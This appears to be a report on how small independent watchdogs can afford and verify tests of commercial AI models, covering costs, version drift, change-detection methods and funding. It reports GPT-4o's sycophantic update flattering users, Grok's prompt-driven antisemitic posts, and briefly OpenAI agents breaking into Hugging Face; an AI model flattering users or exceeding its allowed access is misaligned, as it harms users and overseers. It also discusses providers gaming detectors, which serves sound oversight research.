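Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries and how much it can spend each month. Both limits depend on the customer's usage tier, which rises with its payments or its history as a customer. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes three paid tiers. A customer enters the lowest, Build, after buying $5 of credit, and can then send Astra 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. The highest tier requires only $500 in total purchases. OpenAI says it sets the limits to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and avoid overloading its computers.

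For weekly tests of ordinary questions, these rate limits restrict the watchdog in the example far less than its budget does. A weekly round for one model uses 2.25 million tokens, which OpenAI's lowest paid tier could process in about three minutes. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a lower limit for Fable 5.2 on its Start tier, 100,000 output tokens a minute, so the same round would take about 18 minutes.

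The rate limit is more of a problem when a watchdog needs many answers at once. On election night, it might want 2,000 answers from Fable 5.2 within ten minutes. If each answer used 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, collecting them on the Start tier would take almost an hour, and the facts could change by then. Both companies may also slow a customer whose traffic rises suddenly, even if it is still below its normal limit. For each request, OpenAI counts either its own estimate of the tokens needed or the maximum answer length the customer allows, whichever is larger. A watchdog that sets a high maximum can therefore hit the limit much sooner than it expected.

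Monthly spending caps are a bigger danger to a continuous record. Anthropic's Start tier allows $500 a month. With the same hidden reasoning, the weekly test of Fable 5.2 would cost about $274 a round and reach the cap in the second week. Anthropic then pauses API use until the first day of the next month, unless it agrees to raise the limit sooner. The next tier, Build, allows $1,000, which would run out in the fourth week. New customers may start on an Evaluation tier with even lower limits. In July 2026, Google had a $250 cap on its lowest paid tier and a limit of $10 in any ten minutes. A watchdog should apply for higher limits weeks before a study begins.

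OpenAI warns that paying enough to reach a usage tier doesn't unlock every model, and it provides its free tier only in approved countries. In April 2025 it introduced identity checks for organisations wanting to use some of its advanced models. Someone from the organisation had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such checks make it harder for a banned attacker to return, but they also make it harder for a watchdog to test through a second, anonymous account to see whether the company treats its known account differently.

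### Agent tasks and staff time

Agent tests cost far more than single questions. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as fixing a program or booking a flight. It rereads much of its earlier work at each step, and the customer pays for those tokens again, though often at a discount. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run. That is roughly 60 times the price of a short Astra answer.

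At that average, replacing all 1.04 million answers in the example budget with agent tasks would cost about $1.9 million a year. A small watchdog could instead run each of eight models once on 50 tasks a month for about $8,800 a year, but 50 attempts per model would reveal only very large changes. More and more people use models as agents, so a watchdog that can afford only single questions will miss much of what those people experience.

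Staff time is usually the largest cost, even for simple tests. Reading 20,000 answers a week at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours, so a watchdog needs another model to grade them. At 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per answer, grading a year's answers with Sol would cost about $2,600. A person still has to check a sample of the grades, update questions as the news changes, repair software when a provider retires a model, and investigate odd results. If a full-time employee costs $100,000 a year, a half-time one adds $50,000 to an API bill of about $14,000.

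Automatic checks can reduce this work. Chauvin and colleagues developed one that costs as little as 14 cents a year and can detect that a model has changed. It doesn't measure whether the new version spreads more falsehoods, but a watchdog could use it to decide when to run its full survey.

### Testing the chat app by hand

Even a large API survey may not describe the chat app, partly because the API and the app can run different models. According to OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's GPT-6 menu, GPT-6 Sol handled every setting except Pro, which used the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Someone who tested Astra through the API and reported the results as "GPT-6" would have described what Pro users got, rather than what most people saw.

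Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic redirects many questions about biology or cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to older, less capable models. Most Claude apps do this automatically, but API customers have to set it up themselves. A watchdog that doesn't could record a refusal where an app user would have received an answer. If it does, it needs to record which model answered, or it may attribute an older model's mistake to Fable 5.2.

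OpenAI also sells API access to "chat-latest", which it lists under ChatGPT, for $5 and $30 per million tokens. This model is probably a better guide than Astra to how the ChatGPT app behaves. Running the example test on it for a year would cost $2,860, but an API test leaves out the app's system prompt and saved memories.

A watchdog therefore needs at least some manual tests. The tester should use a fresh account or turn off memory. They should record the date, country, language, subscription and menu setting, and whether the chatbot searched the web. They should also save the full answer and copies of the linked pages, because the pages may change.

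*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, shows how much labour testing AI models takes. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sources, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

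The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem. 31 percent of answers had serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The journalists had asked the chatbots to use material from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which few ordinary users do. The 45 percent is therefore not a good estimate of how often people get a faulty answer about the news, but the request is a weaker reason to discount the gap between Gemini and the other chatbots.

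If collecting and checking each answer took 20 minutes, the study took about 1,000 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. Twenty-two broadcasters with their own journalists could share that work, but a three-person watchdog could not do it every month. It could regularly repeat a small part of the study, perhaps 30 questions in one language, and ask partners to help with a larger round once a year.

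### Models that a small watchdog cannot reach

Some models are available only to approved customers. OpenAI lists prices for its cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, and its life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, but sells them only through "trusted access" programmes. Anthropic offers the advanced cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 to security teams that pass its verification. A watchdog that could afford these models would still have to persuade the company that it had a suitable reason to use them.

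Other restrictions are brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of organisations, and promised access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. A delay of that length does little harm to a watchdog that tracks behaviour over months, but it means that the company and its chosen partners publish the first reports on a new model, when public interest is highest.

Companies also use models internally that no customer can buy. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it did not plan to release a model with that ability for several months. Outsiders could examine the proofs that OpenAI published but could not query the model. An uninvited monitor usually learns of such a model only when the company chooses to mention it.

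The gap between the models watchdogs can test and those Anthropic uses internally could grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Watchdogs can still test Fable 5.2 and the older Claude models, but they can't test newer ones as customers until the pause ends, even if Anthropic's staff already rely on them.

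The security case for these restrictions is strong. Anthropic warns that people could misuse a model as capable as Fable 5.2 for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. It reports that Mythos 5.2 scored almost 90 percent on CVE Rediscovery, a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Attackers could pose as watchdogs to get access to such a model, and even an honest three-person organisation might fail to protect its account from a skilled thief.

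The restrictions matter little to a watchdog that studies news or political bias, since the public mostly gets its answers from models on general sale. But a small organisation that wants to check a company's claims about dangerous abilities would usually have to become an invited evaluator.

### Free credits

Free tiers are of limited use for regular testing. OpenAI's *Compare models* shows no free allowance for its flagship, and CostBench reports none for Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers can instead apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for free credits. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in credits, valid for twelve months, and reviewed applications every three months. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offered credits for research on AI safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend) and reviewed applications monthly.

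At current prices, $1,000 would pay for a year of the example test on Sol, or about three months on Astra. That amount is enough for a pilot study, or to keep a project like DailyBench running for more than six months. But credits from one company pay only for queries to its own models, so a watchdog comparing four companies' models would need four successful applications. Credits don't cover staff, and recipients must still follow the company's usage rules. OpenAI's credits applied only to models that were already public. Credits also create a conflict of interest.

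## Can a watchdog tell which version it tested?

A watchdog usually can't tell which version of a model it tested. It knows which name it requested and when, but the provider controls what runs behind that name and rarely gives outsiders a way to check. Researchers have built cheap tests that detect when an endpoint starts to behave differently, and some cost less than a dollar a year to run hourly. These tests can't identify what the provider changed, and they work through an API rather than a chat app.

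### What can change behind a model's name

Programmers who build on someone else's code normally choose a numbered version, test it, and decide when to upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for hosted AI models, because a provider can change the model without changing the address that customers use. The provider can retrain the model, edit its system prompt or filters, or route requests to a different model or server. It can also save money by storing each weight with fewer digits, which may slightly alter the answers. New hardware can alter them too, because different chips round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change which word comes next.

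Providers don't always make these changes for everyone at once. They may try a new version on a few users first, or serve different versions in different countries. Two watchdogs that ask the same question at the same time may therefore get answers from different versions.

Some changes are accidental, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet nobody detected them for weeks. A watchdog that tested Sonnet 4 at that time would have measured a mixture of working and faulty systems and reported the result as one model's behaviour.

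### GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's hidden instructions

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change in unusual detail. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people who used "GPT-4o" got the old model, the new model, the new model with a different hidden system prompt, and then the old model again.

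A watchdog that tested ChatGPT every Wednesday would have tested it on 23 and 30 April 2025 and missed the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew between those dates. OpenAI had not announced it because it expected the effect to be subtle. Since May 2024, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. The update had done well in pre-release tests, partly because none measured sycophancy. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes. That would help watchdogs, but a company can only announce the effects it knows about.

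Grok's system prompt caused three incidents in 2025, two of which are covered in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In February, hidden instructions shielded Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump from the charge that they spread misinformation. On 14 May, another change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI called both changes unauthorised. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the May change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

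In July, an update to Grok accidentally brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. A watchdog testing Grok once a day would have had only a two-in-three chance of running its test during those hours.

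A watchdog can use published system prompts to date some changes, but not to establish which version it tested. In April 2025, testers found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was steering the answers in other ways, such as further training. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

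The problem can affect regulators. After the Grok image scandal of late 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It remains unclear which version of the model produced the sexualised images of minors and which version replaced it.

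Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that xAI offers Grok in three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed it. The investigation was still open in early December 2026. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app lagged behind the version on X, so anyone checking whether the company fixed the problem has to specify which Grok they mean.

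### Referential stability

Dan Ristea and Vasilios Mavroudis gave this problem a precise definition in May 2026, in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A name has referential stability if it leads to the same system every time someone uses it within a stated context. The context can be a period, a country, a group of customers or a combination of these. In symbols, the name *i* is stable over the context *C* if

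r(i; c) = s for every c in C

Here *c* is a single use of the name, *s* is one configuration (weights, system prompt, filters, hardware and so on), and *r* is the process that leads from the name to a running system. Ristea and Mavroudis write this condition as stable(r, i, C).

Stability therefore depends on how widely people want to apply a result. Suppose a watchdog finds that a model refused 12 percent of its questions on 1 December. If *C* covers one account during one hour, the name may well be stable, but if *C* covers every customer until the end of the year, a single filter change makes it unstable. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if the name is stable over the whole context in which people will use the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system the watchdog tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

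This matters most when a company disputes a finding. If the company repeats the questions in January and reports a refusal rate of 4 percent, the watchdog may have made a mistake, the two tests may have differed slightly, or the model may have changed. No one can tell which from the model's name alone. With ordinary software, hashes solve this problem. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If someone alters the file, the code changes, so anyone can check whether they have the version an auditor examined.

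### OpenAI's fingerprints

For most API customers, the closest thing to a hash is a pinned version, a dated model name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" that the provider says will keep serving the same model. OpenAI has also attached a code called system_fingerprint to API answers, which should identify the configuration that produced each one. It advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed.

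Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether these codes stay the same. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 codes from each of six OpenAI model names, 69,600 in total. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from one American account with identical settings, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
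|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the steadiest pinned version had 37 fingerprints in two months, and no fingerprint accounted for as much as a fifth of any model's answers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint can't serve as a stable reference. That seems right, but fingerprints may still help to show which family of configurations answered a question, even though they can't show that two answers came from the same configuration. The undated name "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name.

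The study measured fingerprint labels, not the model's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't publicly explain what makes a fingerprint change, and a new one could reflect a different group of servers running the same weights. Watchdogs may soon lose access to fingerprints, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated (due for removal) and left it out of its newer API.

### How logprob tracking works

A watchdog can also look for changes in the model's output. Logprob tracking, the 14-cent check that Chauvin and colleagues developed in 2025, does this with a single letter. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of that number, so a token with a 50 percent chance has a logprob of −0.69. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with the answer. A small change to the model can shift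 all of these numbers while the answer stays the same, so they reveal far more than the answer does.

The method has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and save the logprobs that come back.
2. Repeat this several times in each of the two periods to be compared. The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes many customers' requests together.
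3. Average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob in that list instead.
4. Work out how far apart the two sets of averages are.
5. Check whether a gap of that size could be luck.

For step 4, suppose that *n* different tokens appeared, and that token *i* had an average logprob of a_i in the first period and b_i in the second. The gap is

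S = (|a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

For example, suppose a watchdog sends four requests on Monday and four on Friday, and three tokens appear:

| Token | Monday average | Friday average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0.30 |
| "The" | −1.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| "It" | −2.70 | −2.60 | 0.10 |

S is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.20. To see whether this could be due to chance, the watchdog uses a permutation test. It mixes the eight replies together, divides them at random into two groups of four, and calculates S again. If the model has not changed, the S from the real Monday and Friday groups should be typical of the values from random divisions.

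There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two labelled groups of four. If all the Monday and Friday replies were very close to their own day's averages, only the real division and its mirror image would give an S as large as 0.20. The probability of getting such a gap by luck would be 2/70, or about 3 percent, which is reasonable evidence that something changed. With more replies, there are too many divisions to try, so the software tries a random sample of them.

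### How accurate and cheap is it?

Chauvin and colleagues compared logprob tracking with two other methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. MMLU-ALG tests a model on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and checks whether its accuracy has changed. Model Equality Testing (MET) collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and compares the text. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

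| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for logprob tracking and MMLU-ALG overlap, so the lead in accuracy is uncertain. Logprob tracking costs vastly less, mainly because each request uses one or two input tokens and one output token. It can also detect a single step of extra training. However, the largest model in the comparison had 8 billion parameters, and flagship models are probably far larger.

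The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Hosting companies can run the same weights in different ways, so even these models can change, though customers might expect them to be especially stable. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

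These are suspected changes because nobody outside the companies could confirm them. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The example above, with an S of 0.20, would not have counted, so small but real changes may be missing from the total.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while Ristea and Mavroudis found dozens of fingerprints for each OpenAI model. Both studies tested the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob tracker detected no changes there between June and December 2025, but Ristea and Mavroudis found 129 fingerprints under the same name the following spring.

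The studies covered different periods, so OpenAI could have changed how it runs its models in between. More likely, the studies measured different things. A provider that spreads requests across hundreds of slightly different server setups will produce many fingerprints, but the average logprobs can stay nearly constant as long as the mix of setups does. The tracker treats this variation as background noise and looks only for a large, lasting shift.

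The tracker found no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, but it should have found about six if they had changed as often as the average endpoint in the study. A watchdog therefore has some reason to trust OpenAI's pinned versions more than an open model at an unfamiliar hosting company. A changed fingerprint alone isn't enough reason to discard a result. However, neither study rules out small changes, or changes that affect only certain subjects.

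### Limits of logprob tracking

The method's biggest limit is that most endpoints don't return logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, only 164 (23 percent) returned them. Chat apps don't return them either, so the method would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o in ChatGPT or the altered Grok on X.

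Providers can also block the test, sometimes unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught doing this would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is plausible for a large company, but less so for a little-known reseller.

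Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the watchdog changes regularly. If only the private prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also recommend spreading the prompts over many accounts and locations so the tests look like normal traffic. A small watchdog would find this difficult when providers check customers' identities, and it could look like an attempt to evade the providers' rules.

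A watchdog also can't tell from an alarm what caused it. New weights, a new graphics chip and a new system prompt can all shift the logprobs. Some changes, such as a setting that shortens answers when the service is busy, don't affect the first token.

### Methods that work without logprobs

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues describe a method called B3IT that needs only the model's ordinary replies. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the reply switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then chooses the same one of the two tokens every time.

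B3IT first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It sends five of these border inputs 50 times each to record the normal pattern, then checks them regularly with three requests each. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, its three answers will all match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts in the same check is only about one in a thousand.

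B3IT scored 0.9 for accuracy on altered versions of nine open models, at $2.20 a year. The next-best method that works without logprobs scored 0.61 at the same price, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

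Still, B3IT would be little help in a short incident such as Grok's 16-hour incident in July 2025, because the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They also tested only cheap endpoints. The method requires access to the first token the model produces, so it fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, which could rule out many flagship models.

A test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is more promising for current models. It is meant to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The researchers prompt a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and run each of five such prompts 50 times. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. The researchers then compare the reseller's pattern with one from a trusted source,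 usually the developer's own API. The test detected nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 models.

A watchdog could adapt the test to compare OpenAI's own endpoint with a pattern it recorded earlier. For GPT-6 Sol, recording the pattern costs 69 cents and each check costs about 3.5 cents, so daily checks would cost about $13 a year. At the researchers' 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so the watchdog would have to repeat the test before concluding that the model had changed. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or a setting can also trigger an alarm, even when the model is the same.

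A watchdog may not need to run its own detector. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Stability Arena, that reports changes at many endpoints. Its software sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the replies with earlier ones. In November 2025 it monitored the endpoints of several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable, but almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm.

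In December 2025 the website flagged a change at another host, Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. The website had correctly detected a change, but a watchdog would have been wrong to report it as a new model.

### Proof from the provider

Only the provider can prove which system produced an answer. One way is cryptographic attestation, in which the model runs inside a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. When the system starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if the weights or settings change. It then signs each answer with a key tied to that hash. A watchdog could publish the hash with its results, as software auditors do, without the provider having to reveal the weights.

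A provider could train a new version to give the old answers to known test prompts. No outside test can reliably detect this, but attestation would. Watchdogs would still have to trust the provider somewhat, because one that controls the whole attestation system could cheat. Attestation would also be expensive, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that AI services don't yet have the systems needed to manage the keys.

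A provider could instead send a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a busy service. A faster method, TOPLOC, also needs the provider's cooperation. Providers have little reason to pay for these methods unless large customers or regulators demand them, and a small watchdog can't force providers to use them.

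### What a watchdog can claim

Without attestation, a watchdog can still make a precise claim about what it observed. It might report that on 1 December 2026, between 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, a named endpoint refused 300 of 2,500 questions from an American account with default settings. That claim remains true whatever the provider does later. The watchdog should also save every answer so that others can check its grading even if they can no longer reach the same system.

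A watchdog can strengthen the claim by running a change detector just before and just after the test. If neither run detects a change, the watchdog can reasonably treat the 2,500 answers as coming from one system, or from a steady mixture of similar ones. But it can't claim that this was the system described in the developer's system card, or that the model still refuses 12 percent of such questions.

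A watchdog can report a change over time without knowing which versions it tested. If the same questions, sent to the same model name, produced a refusal rate of 5 percent in November and 12 percent in December, customers who used that name got more refusals, whichever version was behind it. That is the important finding for a watchdog that studies what the public receives. It needs to know the version only to explain the rise.

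The watchdog also can't tell how the model behaved between tests. If it found the same refusal rate on 1 and 8 December, it should report the rate for those two dates rather than write that the model behaved the same all week.

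## Who pays for watchdogs?

Foundations and wealthy donors fund most of the best-known outside testers of AI. Smaller groups rely on short grants, free credits and unpaid work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Shareholders in AI companies provide a growing part of the rest. The field has plenty of money in 2026, but little of it suits a three-person organisation that wants to run the same test every week for years.

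### Who funds the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies the evaluators, and their funders, behind the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards from AI developers. Of these evaluations, 68 percent were internal. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, and the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' reports. Some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

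A small set of foundations, companies and governments funded outside evaluators. Funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. If one of those funders changes its priorities, several evaluators could lose funding in the same year.

The study counts only disclosed funding and covers only the tests that developers chose to cite. A developer has little reason to cite a watchdog that starts testing after a model's release. The study therefore provides good evidence about invited evaluators and the makers of popular benchmarks, but almost none about who pays for uninvited monitoring.

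### How much comes from Coefficient Giving?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, publishes the size of most of its large donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient since June 2022, worth $47.8 million. The latest, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. All the other donations with a published amount add up to $2.2 million, so Coefficient gave about 96 percent of the published total. Coefficient's share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because the list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and Epoch's income from contracts.

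Coefficient also pays for much of Redwood Research, one of two nonprofits that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood received a grant of $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, about organisations like Redwood, and he replied that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

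The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026, gives rough estimates of funding for the whole field of AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient gave about $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the total from all listed funders. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient and almost $800 million from everyone else.

The $1 billion figure is probably too high. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and The Next Web reports that roughly half of this is for global health charities. The other half has to cover AI, animal welfare and several other causes. Coefficient's share of AI safety funding in 2026 is therefore more likely to be around half. These totals also include academic research, training courses and policy work, so watchdogs get only part of them, probably a small part.

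Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Coefficient gave away around $1 billion that year, so the couple still supplied roughly four-fifths.

### Donors who own AI shares

Transluce, the nonprofit AI lab that tested whether models respond differently to AI researchers, got 6 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were all unrestricted. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

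The 38 percent figure may understate how much of Transluce's money comes from wealth made in AI, because Transluce's policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It would exclude someone who left Anthropic in March and donated shares in April, or a foundation that had made its money from AI investments.

METR, the other nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack, does not accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

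Unlike most small watchdogs, METR can afford to refuse some funding because it has many other donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million, with no single source providing half or more. The difference would keep METR running for about eight months.

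Donations from AI shareholders could soon become much larger. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has reached anyone yet. Nobody has promised any of it to watchdogs, and global health and animal welfare charities want it too.

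The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, already donates money. The bulletin forecasts that the foundation will spend $250 million in 2026 on AI resilience, which includes model safety. Transluce's policy classifies the foundation as an AI developer, so a grant from it would count as company money.

Coefficient's fortune came mainly from Facebook, so AI wealth does not clearly dominate the field yet. But the older funders also have ties to the AI industry. When Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, it named Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among its investors. Tallinn now funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences, and the Center has become Macroscopic Ventures. These three, like Coefficient, are among the main funders in the bulletin. It is unclear how much of their current giving comes from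 Anthropic shares.

This creates a financial risk even if dependence on these donors doesn't affect what evaluators publish. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny, perhaps just when companies under financial pressure most needed watching. Epoch AI has added to its exposure by investing some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that these investments will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. That reasoning holds if rapid AI progress lifts share prices, but not if a scandal or crash lowers them.

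### Contracts with governments and AI companies

Governments pay for some of this work, but they are not the main funder of any of the better-known nonprofits. METR receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI has advised the same office and a British government department. Governments usually contract for advice or a specific method, which may not leave the evaluator money for a public record of its own.

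AI companies pay watchdogs more directly. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several other possible funders first. OpenAI owns the questions and can see all of them with their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch held back. Epoch has also done paid evaluation work for Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients, and spends the profits mainly on its public research.

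Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or users, considers fees less compromising than gifts. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients to pay a fair market price, refuses any job where the pay depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A fixed fee makes it clear what the company bought, but an evaluator that depends on fees still needs its clients to come back.

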